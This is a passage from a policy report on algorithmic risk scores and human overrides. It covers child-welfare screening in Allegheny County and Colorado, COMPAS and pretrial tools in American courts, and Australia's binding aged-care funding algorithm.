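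A smaller gap is an improvement only if the decisions are at least as good. If Black children in the county were at greater risk, equal rates would leave some of them unprotected. In the first analysis, the score alone appeared 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers. After the correction, it was 2 points less accurate, at 48.4 per cent against the workers' 50.4. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell which was better. The researchers had counted an investigation as correct if the county removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. But opening an investigation makes removal more likely, so the decision affects the outcome used to judge it.

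The researchers watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021 to find out why workers departed from the score. Several said that the tool gave too little weight to the allegation itself. In one case the tool gave a family the highest score, 20, but the caseworker wanted to screen out the report because the child was already in custody and a visit would have achieved nothing. In another, the score was only 11, but the caseworker recommended an investigation because she was worried by the combination of a drug allegation, young children, a recent truancy report and untreated dental problems.

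Workers also distrusted scores based on a long history with public services. The county's data include a poorer family's use of a public clinic but not a wealthier family's private therapy. One worker quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) gave no weight to a ten-year-old prison sentence. Black families tend to have more contact with public services, so a worker who discounts old records will reduce the racial gap even if she never thinks about race. A supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". Five caseworkers did consider race, to account for people who report Black families too readily.

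These explanations are plausible, but the researchers had shown the workers figures on the racial gap and asked how they interpreted them. The figures came from 2016 to 2018, and by 2021 staff were using a newer version of the tool.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Neither Allegheny study could establish whether children were better off because workers had the score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills 2025) tested this in a large Colorado county with a similar tool. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. It randomly assigned households to two groups, and the teams that screened reports could look up a score from 1 to 20 for only one of them. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again.

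Teams of about five people met each weekday morning and had to agree on what to do with each report. The score predicted whether the county would remove the child within two years. It drew mainly on the household's earlier contact with child welfare and did not use the new allegation. Teams did not have to consult the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

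Grimon and Mills then followed the children through hospital records, which neither the teams nor the program had used. There were about 166 hospital admissions for injury per 1,000 children without the tool and about 34 fewer with it, a fall of 21 per cent. This result is somewhat uncertain, because a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time if the tool had no effect (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. All six fell, although none of the individual falls was significant at the 5 per cent level.

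The teams achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores, not by following the score. They investigated about 30 per cent of reports in both groups, and they were hardly more likely to investigate children with high scores than those with low ones, with or without the tool. Investigators found injuries on about 6 per cent of the children they visited without the tool and about 11 per cent with it.

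The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When the score was available, they wrote more about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. The score apparently saved workers some of the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the caller had just told them.

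An auditor who had looked only at how closely the teams' decisions matched the scores would have concluded that the tool had no effect. A high rate of disagreement therefore does not prove that advice is useless. Predicted risk also does not measure how much an investigation would help. Thirty per cent of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another visit might have added little.

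Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the tool would also do better than the score alone, or than a rule requiring them to investigate above a certain score. They based this estimate on simulations, because the county could not legally or practically let the program decide. The trial itself supports giving workers a score over giving them none. It was part of a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the tool with colleagues, but the use of separate hospital records makes her involvement less worrying.

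*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman 2026) gives a less flattering picture, based on verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers noticed only very high or very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they objected that it relied on old data and left out context, and they were unlikely to change their decision. These objections are sound, but a worker can also use them to defend a decision she has already made, and we can tell the difference only from outcomes, such as the hospital visits in Colorado.

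### Why these workers could say no

Hotline workers know what the caller said, which the program's data does not include, and they can check the family's records themselves. Access to this information seems to matter more than an explanation of the score, which neither county provided. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that an explanation could have led to worse decisions in Allegheny County if workers had trusted the summary on the screen and stopped reading the original records.

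Workers also had time to use this information. The Allegheny hotline receives fewer calls in a year than Robodebt sent letters in a week at its peak. In Colorado, the teams spent at least 15 minutes on about a quarter of reports.

Before the Colorado trial, trainers used examples to teach workers when a score should not decide whether to investigate. A clear allegation of sexual abuse needs an investigation whatever the score, even if the child has no history. No investigation is needed when a new report describes nothing that the law treats as abuse or neglect, even if the child has a long history. In Allegheny County, many workers had screened calls for years before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of hotline screening, finds that less experienced workers' decisions match the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked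 without a tool. As experienced staff leave, the county may therefore lose some of its protection against misleading scores.

Finally, disagreeing with the score had few drawbacks for workers. Colorado's managers encouraged them to consult it but did not penalise them for ignoring it. In Allegheny County, rejecting a mandatory label meant extra work for a supervisor, yet staff did so fairly often. Cheng and colleagues found that staff rejected the label for 21 per cent of the children concerned, lower than the 34 per cent in the earlier study, which used different data and counted only labels that had appeared on the screen. Workers also routinely discussed doubtful cases with each other, so they seldom had to defend a disagreement alone.

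Researchers have not varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which are essential. Independent information is probably the hardest to do without, because even a worker with plenty of time and a sympathetic manager cannot correct a score if she has only the information the program used.

### Objections to the scores and the overrides

Some critics object to the data used to calculate the score. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes the argument that agencies already watch some families too closely, and that the resulting records build this bias into tools like Allegheny County's. Workers can discount an old record, as some of those interviewed did, but they cannot supply the missing records of families who use private services. The county has replied that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 per cent of families. Other records that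 poorer families accumulate, such as those from public mental health care, could still raise their scores.

The predicted outcomes are also open to dispute, because foster care placement is a decision by child welfare authorities and a new report about a child depends on who chooses to call. If authorities remove children from poor families too readily, a model could predict those removals perfectly and recommend more of them. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) includes the question of whether the tool merely predicts what the system will do. The Colorado hospital records partly answer this question, because children with higher scores there later had more hospital visits associated with maltreatment.

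Overrides can introduce bias too. In Colorado, teams without the tool investigated Black children with low scores far more often than other children with low scores. When teams could see the scores, the rates were similar. This result comes from only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. An earlier draft of the study also reported a highly significant narrowing of differences in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged groups, but a software error caused this result, and the corrected estimates are compatible with no change.

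Allowing staff to reject a score does not by itself make decisions fairer. Workers in Allegheny County may have offset a bias in the score, but in Colorado, the score may have offset the workers' own bias. Some studies of American judges have also found that their departures from risk scores widened racial gaps.

### The tool since 2018

An evaluation commissioned by the county found that the first version of the tool had made decisions to investigate more accurate, but may have made decisions not to investigate slightly less accurate. Allegheny County introduced a second version in December 2018 and now describes the tool as predicting foster care placement, with no mention of new reports. According to Cheng and colleagues, the second version dropped public benefits as an input and added birth records. It also introduced a low-risk label, and cases with that label are not investigated unless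 a supervisor overrides the default. Staff who want to investigate despite a low-risk label therefore face a procedural barrier similar to the one for declining to investigate despite a high score.

The federal government's position is mixed. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an article in a campaigning newsletter, reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination by the tool has been open since 2022 without public findings. It also reports that a federal programme invited child welfare agencies to apply by July 2026 for up to ten grants of US$400,000 to US$600,000 each, which they could use to pilot predictive tools, including tools for screening hotline calls.

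## Risk scores in American courts and what judges do with them

Judges are even freer to reject a score than hotline workers in Allegheny County, because no manager can tell a judge to follow it. This report includes courts because researchers have measured departures from algorithmic advice more thoroughly there than anywhere else. American courts record whether released defendants came back for trial and whether police arrested them again. Many also assign cases to judges more or less at random, so researchers can compare judges who dealt with similar defendants. However, findings about judges may not hold for an agency such as a benefits office, because judges are independent of the government that supplies the score, hear arguments from both sides and usually see the defendant in person.

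American judges see risk scores at two stages. At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial and on what conditions, such as a deposit of money. At sentencing, a judge decides what sentence to give a convicted defendant.

### A secret score in a sentencing report

The best-known ruling on risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent.

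Before sentencing, the judge received a report on Loomis that included scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The company Northpointe had designed this program to help prison and probation staff place and treat offenders, and in 2012 Wisconsin's corrections department chose it for statewide use. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce three risk scores from 1 to 10, for pretrial misconduct, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three.

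According to the report, the scores were not meant to determine how harsh a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were factors in deciding the appropriate sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

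Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not check the scores' accuracy because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. He also objected that the scores described groups rather than him as an individual, and that they took his sex into account.

### Why the court allowed it

The court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it noted that Loomis had received the same report as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers about his record. The list showed 12 previous arrests, for example, and he could have corrected that number if it was wrong. But he could check only the inputs. If COMPAS gave arrests twice the weight they deserved, neither Loomis nor the judge could have noticed.

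The objection that the scores were based on data about groups was harder to answer, because Northpointe's own guide supported it. The corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision would get a medium or high score for violence without having committed a violent offence. The court accepted that a sentence determined by such a score might violate the right to an individual sentence. It allowed judges to use the scores because they would weigh them against other evidence and disregard those that did not fit. The department expected its staff to disagree with the program in about 10 per cent of cases.

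Men reoffend more often than women, so a program that ignored sex would misjudge the risk for both. The court added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

Using the score was therefore constitutional largely because it was advisory, and the court set limits to keep it advisory. Judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They may consider it when deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, as long as it is not the determinative factor. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

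These limits are hard to apply together. The court also allowed judges to use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, but a judge who does this is using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison. The court upheld Loomis's sentence even though the judge had cited a high score as a reason against probation, so the limits don't seem to mean that a score may help a defendant but not harm him.

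The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge had said at a later hearing that it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. The court concluded that he had given the scores "little or no weight". The judge may well have been right, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But nobody can test a judge's claim that the sentence would have been the same, and a judge whose sentence is under challenge has an obvious reason to make it.

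Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, by contrast, sent its case back for evidence on the same question. A defendant in Wisconsin must also show by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor, whereas EU data protection law places the burden of proof on the organisation that uses the data.

### Five warnings

The court required every future sentencing report with COMPAS scores to set out these limits and five warnings:

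- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
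- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, doubted that these warnings would make judges much more sceptical. One reason for doubt is that a judge cannot work out from the warnings how far to discount a score. The court cited an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low-risk more often than Black defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. A judge who believes it still does not know whether to treat a Black defendant's score of 8 as a 7 or a 4, or whether to raise a white defendant's score.

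Loomis's case also gives little reason to expect the new warnings to work. The report in his case already contained a warning not to use the scores to decide on prison, but the judge still cited them when he ruled out probation. The new warnings are more detailed, but they are still text in a report that also contains a bar chart of the scores.

Two justices agreed with the result but wanted a stricter rule. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that a judge may "consider" a score but may not "rely" on it. The distinction is hard to enforce because a judge who relied on the score can write the same reasons as one who only considered it.

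Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. This would at least force judges to think about the tool, although they could soon settle on a standard paragraph. She cited a study in which four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. She also complained that lawyers on both sides could answer few of the justices' questions about how COMPAS works, and that her colleagues had refused Northpointe's offer to submit a brief when "the court needed all the help it could get." A trial judge who is given a list of warnings is hardly better placed to understand the tool.

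### Kentucky's judges return to old habits

None of the work discussed here measured how Wisconsin's judges responded to the warnings, but Kentucky's experience with bail gives an idea of how long a new legal duty can influence judges. Kentucky's judges already saw risk scores before June 2011. From then on, they also received a recommendation when a score was below a certain cut-off, according to Plausibly Exogenous (2023), in *Algorithmic Help*, a newsletter on economic research. The state also required them to consider the assessment, though they could still reject it.

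Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied what happened next. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and by more among those with low or moderate scores. But judges "were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared.

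The 13 points overstate how many people avoided jail, because some of those released would have paid bail and gone home anyway. The decline also does not prove that judges were wrong to return to their habits. They might have learned which recommendations were unreliable, or simply stopped paying attention. To find out which, researchers would need to know whether the defendants whom judges stopped releasing were more likely to miss court or commit crimes than those they continued to release.

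The timing may be the most useful part of this result for an agency. An evaluator would have found a large effect in Kentucky after six months but less than half that effect after five years, although judges had the same duty to consider the score at both times. In a brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) likewise concluded that the effects of risk scores "depend crucially on how judges use them".

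### Are judges right when they override?

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) measures whether judges improve on the algorithm when they override its recommendations. It studies bail hearings in a large mid-Atlantic city that adopted a pretrial risk score before most of the country. The data begin in October 2016, according to the NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Judges there often overrode the recommendation, for defendants with both low and high scores.

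The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 75 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had released the 75 per cent with the lowest risk scores. Comparing misconduct rates alone would be unfair to lenient judges, because a judge who releases almost everyone will see more missed court dates and new arrests than a strict colleague, even if she predicts them better.

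Some of those low-scoring defendants stayed in jail because a judge overrode the algorithm, so nobody can observe whether they would have come back for trial. But the city assigned cases to judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants, and some judges released far more of the low-scoring ones than other judges did. The following figures are invented to illustrate the method.

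| Low-scoring defendants | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge A | 70% | 10% |
| Judge B | 80% | 11% |
| Judge C | 90% | 12% |
| Estimate if judges released everyone | 100% | 13% |

Misconduct rises by one point for every ten points of additional releases. If this trend holds, 13 per cent of the whole group would miss court or face a new arrest. If the group makes up 75 per cent of all defendants, the algorithm could release 75 per cent of defendants with 13 per cent misconduct. A judge who releases the same share with 15 per cent misconduct has done worse than the algorithm.

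The last row is an extrapolation, which is more reliable when the most lenient judges detain fewer defendants. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extended the line in several ways and when they instead put upper and lower limits on the missing outcomes.

They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In the 2023 working paper, which gives more detail, nearly 70 per cent of all judges would have had less misconduct if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate among people released by 2.4 percentage points. That is an increase of 15 per cent, so the average rate must have been about 16 per cent.

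The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm, and their decisions were fairer. An auditor could not have identified them from their override rates, because good and bad judges rejected recommendations about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The two groups also had similar experience and political affiliations, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

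The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After a defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants in later cases. This did not detectably reduce their defendants' misconduct rates.

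The law in this city limits bail decisions to the risk of misconduct, which makes it harder to defend the weaker judges by arguing that they were pursuing other goals, such as keeping a parent at home with her children. Judges also did about as badly when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones. That defense would be stronger in an agency whose officials may lawfully consider hardship.

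The results give a reason to restrict overrides by most judges, but they do not show that the score was useless to those judges. Every judge in the study could see the score, so the study had no comparison group that decided without it.

### A randomised trial with and without the score

Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, starting in 2017. The assessment estimates risk from a defendant's age and criminal record and comes with a recommendation on bail. Judges received it in a random selection of cases and decided the rest without it. The researchers could therefore compare judges' decisions with and without the score, and then estimate what would have happened if decisions had followed the score alone.

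Random assignment also helps researchers study outcomes that nobody observes, such as how detained defendants would have behaved if released. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 defendants in each group, judges without the score release 700, of whom 560 behave well. Judges with the score also release 700, of whom 574 behave well. Because chance formed the groups, each should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. Judges with the score must therefore have detained about 14 fewer such people, though no one can tell which detainees would have behaved well.

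The comparison with the score alone is less certain because no case in the trial was decided that way. When a judge did not release someone who would have been released under the score, researchers cannot observe what that person would have done if released, so they can only calculate a range of possible results.

The score had little effect on the judges' decisions and did not make their choices about cash bail more accurate. The score by itself did worse than the judges. This result is compatible with the finding that 90 per cent of judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies used different tests. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. Imai and colleagues tested the recommendations without adjusting them. An algorithm that ranks defendants well can still fail the second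 test if its designers set the cut-off so strictly that it recommends cash bail for many people who do not need it.

The studies also involved different programs and different judges, and the better judges in the mid-Atlantic city outperformed their algorithm. An agency deciding whether its staff should be able to reject a score cannot assume that either result applies to it. In child-protection screening, for example, workers with a score appear to have made better choices without following it closely.

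### Advice that binds without a rule

None of these judges had to follow the score, but a judge might still feel that she had little choice. If she releases a man whom the program rated high-risk and he commits a violent crime, newspapers will report that she ignored the warning. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022, revised 2024) models this pressure mathematically.

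The judge can make two mistakes. She can jail someone who would have behaved well, at a cost of *w*, or release someone who then misses court or commits a crime, at a cost of *r*. Let *p* be the probability that the defendant will misbehave, given everything she knows, including the recommendation. The expected cost of release is *p* × *r*, and the expected cost of jail is (1 − *p*) × *w*. She should release him if *p* is no higher than

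*w* / (*w* + *r*).

If a wrongful release is three times as bad as a wrongful detention, *w* is 1 and *r* is 3, and the judge should release anyone whose risk is 25 per cent or less.

Now the program recommends jail. If she releases the defendant anyway and he misbehaves, she suffers an additional personal cost, *d*, such as an audit, bad publicity or simply the feeling that she should have listened. She will then release him only if *p* is no higher than

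*w* / (*w* + *r* + *d*).

| Personal cost of a wrong override (*d*) | Highest risk at which she releases against the recommendation |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 25% |
| 6 | 10% |
| 96 | 1% |

In every row, the judge gets the same information from the recommendation and is equally free under the law to reject it. But when the cost is 96, she will follow almost every recommendation to jail someone, so the advice has become a default and is close to binding. The U.S. Supreme Court described the same mechanism in *Bennett v. Spear*.

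Her caution harms other people. Suppose the program recommends jailing 200 defendants whose risk the judge puts at 18 per cent. If she released them all, about 36 would misbehave, for a total harm of 108. If she jailed them all, she would wrongly detain about 164, for a total harm of 164. With *d* at 6 she jails them, although she knows that releasing them would do less harm overall.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that if judges are afraid to reject a recommendation to jail someone, the program should make that recommendation less often. It could also make no recommendation when the case is uncertain. The judge would then know that the case is close and could use her own information without being blamed for disagreeing. When a program shows a score instead of a recommendation, its designers may do better to hide the score in borderline cases, though this withholds some useful information.

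Some evidence of this effect comes from Kentucky, where from June 2011 only some cases came with a recommendation. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used this difference in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent. For example, if judges would otherwise have been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases, they were now lenient in 65 to 70. Judges had been able to see the scores all along, so new information about risk is not an obvious explanation. Albright considers the result consistent with recommendations reducing judges' liability for mistakes. In the model, if being able to put part of the blame on a program halves the cost of a wrongful release from 3 to 1.5, the judge will release people with a risk of up to 40 per cent instead of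 25.

The same reasoning might explain why Stevenson found that the effect faded. Judges who rejected recommendations and suffered no consequences may have gradually concluded that doing so would do them little harm. Nobody seems to have tested this. Caseworkers can expect worse consequences than judges, because managers can audit their files, withhold promotion or dismiss them, so studies of judges may understate how strongly advice constrains other officials.

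Discouraging overrides is not always harmful, however. The model assumes that the judge interprets her own information correctly, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic city apparently did not. Requiring judges to justify each override would deter some of their bad ones. It would also deter overrides by the 10 per cent of judges whose overrides improved on the algorithm. Those judges override about as often as their colleagues, so a court could identify them only by tracking the outcomes of their decisions.

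## Australia's aged care assessment, where staff must accept the result

Since 1 November 2025, Australia's health department has not let assessors override the funding level that a program calculates for ongoing home care, even if they justify the change. An assessor still interviews the older person and enters the answers into the program. The case helps to separate two protections that usually come together, because the department has kept much of the slowness of human work but removed the assessor's judgment about the result.

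### From the interview to the funding level

The program, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), determines who receives what under Support at Home, a scheme that pays for services such as physiotherapy, cleaning and gardening to help older people avoid moving into residential care. The assessors work for organisations contracted by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, the department awarded five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in December 2024.

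An assessor works through a structured questionnaire with the applicant. It contains 11 standard, clinically validated tests, covering areas such as mobility, memory, continence and depression. The assessor uses the tests that seem relevant, so she still exercises clinical judgment over what to test and record.

An algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level in three steps, according to officials' papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. It rates what the person can do, then how well they manage with the help they have, and finally adjusts for "compounding factors" that make their care more complex than that of similar people. Two women who both need help with washing would get the same rating in the first step, but probably different ones in the second if only one has a daughter who helps her every morning. If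 the woman without help also has dementia, the third step might raise her level again.

The result is one of eight levels of ongoing support, a place in a more basic home support programme, or a finding that the person is not eligible. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, a critical commentary, puts level 1 at A$10,731 a year and level 8 at A$78,106. Adjacent levels therefore differ by about A$9,600 on average, and a mistake of one level changes a person's support by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, depending on the levels involved.

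A separate algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue. If it sets that priority too low, someone with the right funding level can still go without help for most of a year.

HelloCare (2025) reports that the department insists the process is based on rules and is not artificial intelligence. That is accurate in the sense that the same answers always produce the same level. But an internal email from October 2025 describes the third step as a set of regression equations, a statistical technique that the Austrian employment service also used to score jobseekers. Someone had to estimate the weights in those equations from data, and the weights can be wrong even if the program applies them perfectly.

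### What the trial left open

Much of the data came from a three-month trial that the department began in April 2023, in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to check whether the data were good enough to build a classification system.

The total number of participants was large, but the two incontinence scales and the depression scale were each completed by fewer than 3 per cent of them, or fewer than about 660 people. Taylor Fry thought that most participants had probably not met the criteria for these tests. Assessors also rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important.

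Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data suited a system that would "operate alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly". It said the possibility of keeping a human decision-maker was important to its opinion, and it considered whether the algorithm could replace that person to be outside its task. It also advised running such a system for a period without affecting anyone's funding, and urged the department to validate the data further.

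The output was advisory for a while. HelloCare reports that a May 2025 guide for assessors let them accept or adjust the result and encouraged them to consider the older person's goals.

On 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home and the new Aged Care Act took effect, the department withdrew this freedom in a revised manual. Assessors could still depart from the result to recommend residential care or a short-term service, such as end-of-life care or rehabilitation, but they could not move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing support. Officials wrote in a script for phone calls to the assessment organisations that the result "must be accepted by the assessor".

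The officials expected assessors to ask how anyone could know that the algorithm was right, and prepared the answer that it rested on more than 22,000 assessments. This answer is weak because a large sample can show what assessors and experts tend to recommend, but not whether their recommendations keep people well. According to the Hindustan Times commentary, experts had estimated how much support people with particular answers would need, and no public evidence shows that anyone checked these estimates against the care people later received and how they fared. If the experts underestimated the needs of people with dementia, an algorithm based on ten times as many assessments would still underestimate them.

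### A ban that follows from the Rules

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing justified the change mainly on legal grounds. An official called an assessment delegate approves a person's access to funded services under section 65 of the Act and decides the person's classification level under section 78. The classification decision must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the Aged Care Rules 2025. Section 81-10 of the Rules defines who belongs in each level, and the department interpreted it as allowing only the program's level.

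However, according to the email that mentions regression equations, the Rules set out the first two steps of the calculation but not the equations for the third, so neither an applicant nor her lawyer could work out her level from the Rules. The omission also makes it somewhat harder to argue that the Rules dictate a particular result. A court might accept that section 81-10 brings in the equations indirectly, but outsiders cannot see how the department dealt with this point because it withheld parts of its legal discussion when it released the papers.

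The official who wrote the email thought independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later the Commonwealth Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". They were probably talking about different things, since anyone with the equations can follow them, but the public did not have them.

Officials justified the change by the wording of the Rules and the need for consistent results. It does not seem to have been prompted by evidence that assessors were making bad corrections. Officials also told assessors there would be no exception for First Nations people. The tool instead offers them some culturally adapted tests.

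The software still has an override function, which prompts the assessor for a reason. The department announced that from 1 November it would monitor how often assessors overrode results and raise improper use with their employers as part of contract management, although it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. The Austrian employment service, by contrast, had planned to watch for advisers who accepted its program's result too often.

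### The official who signs without power to change the result

Several people handle an application, and their responsibility does not match their influence over the level.

| Person | Task | Influence on the level of ongoing support |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Interviews the applicant and records the answers | Indirect, through the answers |
| Assessment delegate | Makes the decision under section 78 | None, apart from having errors in the record corrected |
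| Official on review | Reconsiders the decision at the applicant's request | Can correct the record, but apparently has to apply the same Rules |
| Designers of the Rules and the algorithm | Set the criteria and weights | Complete, but only for all applicants at once |

The delegate is legally the decision-maker, but she must accept the result. Her position resembles that of a French mayor who signs a refusal because the state's heritage architect objects to the building work. But the architect has looked at the particular building and can change his mind, while in Australia nobody who considered the applicant's case chose the applicant's level.

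The English rule against fettering discretion would not help the applicant either, because on the department's reading the delegate has no discretion. A government can avoid that rule by writing the score into the statute or the rules.

It is less clear whether signing a result that staff must accept counts as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax officer entered details into a program that generated a letter to a man who owed tax and interest. The letter appeared to settle the whole debt for a lump sum, which he paid. The tax office later claimed more interest and argued that it had never decided to waive the interest. Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed. They held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it, and that no officer had gone through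 that mental process. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to change with the way officials work.

A delegate who reads an assessment and approves level 4 would probably satisfy the majority's test in *Pintarich*, because she has reached a conclusion, even though only one was open to her. It is less certain that a delegate who approves a batch of results without reading them would satisfy it. A ruling that there had been no decision might not help the applicant, who could lose her approval and have nothing to appeal against. In *Pintarich*, the taxpayer wanted the computer's letter to count as a decision. Legislators can avoid the difficulty with a provision like Spain's or Austria's on automated acts, but they then have to admit that no official made the decision.

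Putting the delegate's name on the letter does little to make the delegate more careful, because the delegate cannot change the assigned level and can only check the assessment answers for errors.

Assessors seem to be in the most uncomfortable position. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* accuses the department of forbidding assessors to correct the tool and then holding them responsible for its mistakes. Monique Ryan, a member of parliament, replied that the department had "missed the point". Suppose an 84-year-old man gets level 3 and his assessor thinks he needs level 5. She may have recorded an answer badly, or the equations may give too little weight to his condition. The department can check both possibilities, but she cannot tell which is true without the equations, so she cannot defend herself.

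### The case for a uniform result

The government's main argument is fairness between applicants. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the department has said that aged care money is limited and that standard results let it share the money consistently and equitably. If one assessor is generous and another strict, two people with the same needs will receive different amounts, and the person with the more persuasive family may well receive more.

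Overrides could also be expensive. An assessor who has spent an hour or two in someone's living room will find it easier to raise their level than to lower it. Raising 10,000 people by one level would cost about A$96 million a year, at an average of A$9,600 each. With a fixed budget, other people would have to receive less or wait longer. The department also has some reason to doubt that professionals always improve on an algorithm, because most of the American bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made worse decisions when they overrode one.

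Consistent results can still be wrong. Suppose 1,000 people all need level 5. An algorithm that puts all of them at level 4 is consistent but wrong every time. Assessors who may override it might put 700 people at level 5, 150 at level 4 and 150 at level 6, which is less consistent but right in 70 per cent of cases. The government would need to know how often the algorithm is wrong before it could claim that consistency is worth having.

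The results are also less uniform than they appear, because two assessors can record different answers about the same person. One may write that a man can wash himself, while the other notices that he hasn't done so for a week. An assessor can also choose the answers that lead to the level she thinks is right, and the department then loses consistency and accurate records. If assessors could openly override the result and give their reasons, the department would at least see where experienced staff think the algorithm fails.

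Aged Care Minister Sam Rae has also defended the tool by referring to the earlier Home Care Packages program, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*. Poor allocation under that program would be a good reason to replace it, but not necessarily with a binding algorithm, since an advisory one could also have corrected much of the old inconsistency. It would be more useful to compare the algorithm's results with the adjustments assessors made when they were still allowed to.

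Banning overrides saves little time here, so speed, often the strongest argument for automation, matters less. The Australian National Audit Office found that in October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for a person to interview and assess them, and that the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. An algorithm can calculate the level instantly whether or not the assessor may reject it, so a ban saves only the minutes the assessor would have spent thinking about the result and writing down their reasons.

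### Complaints and corrections

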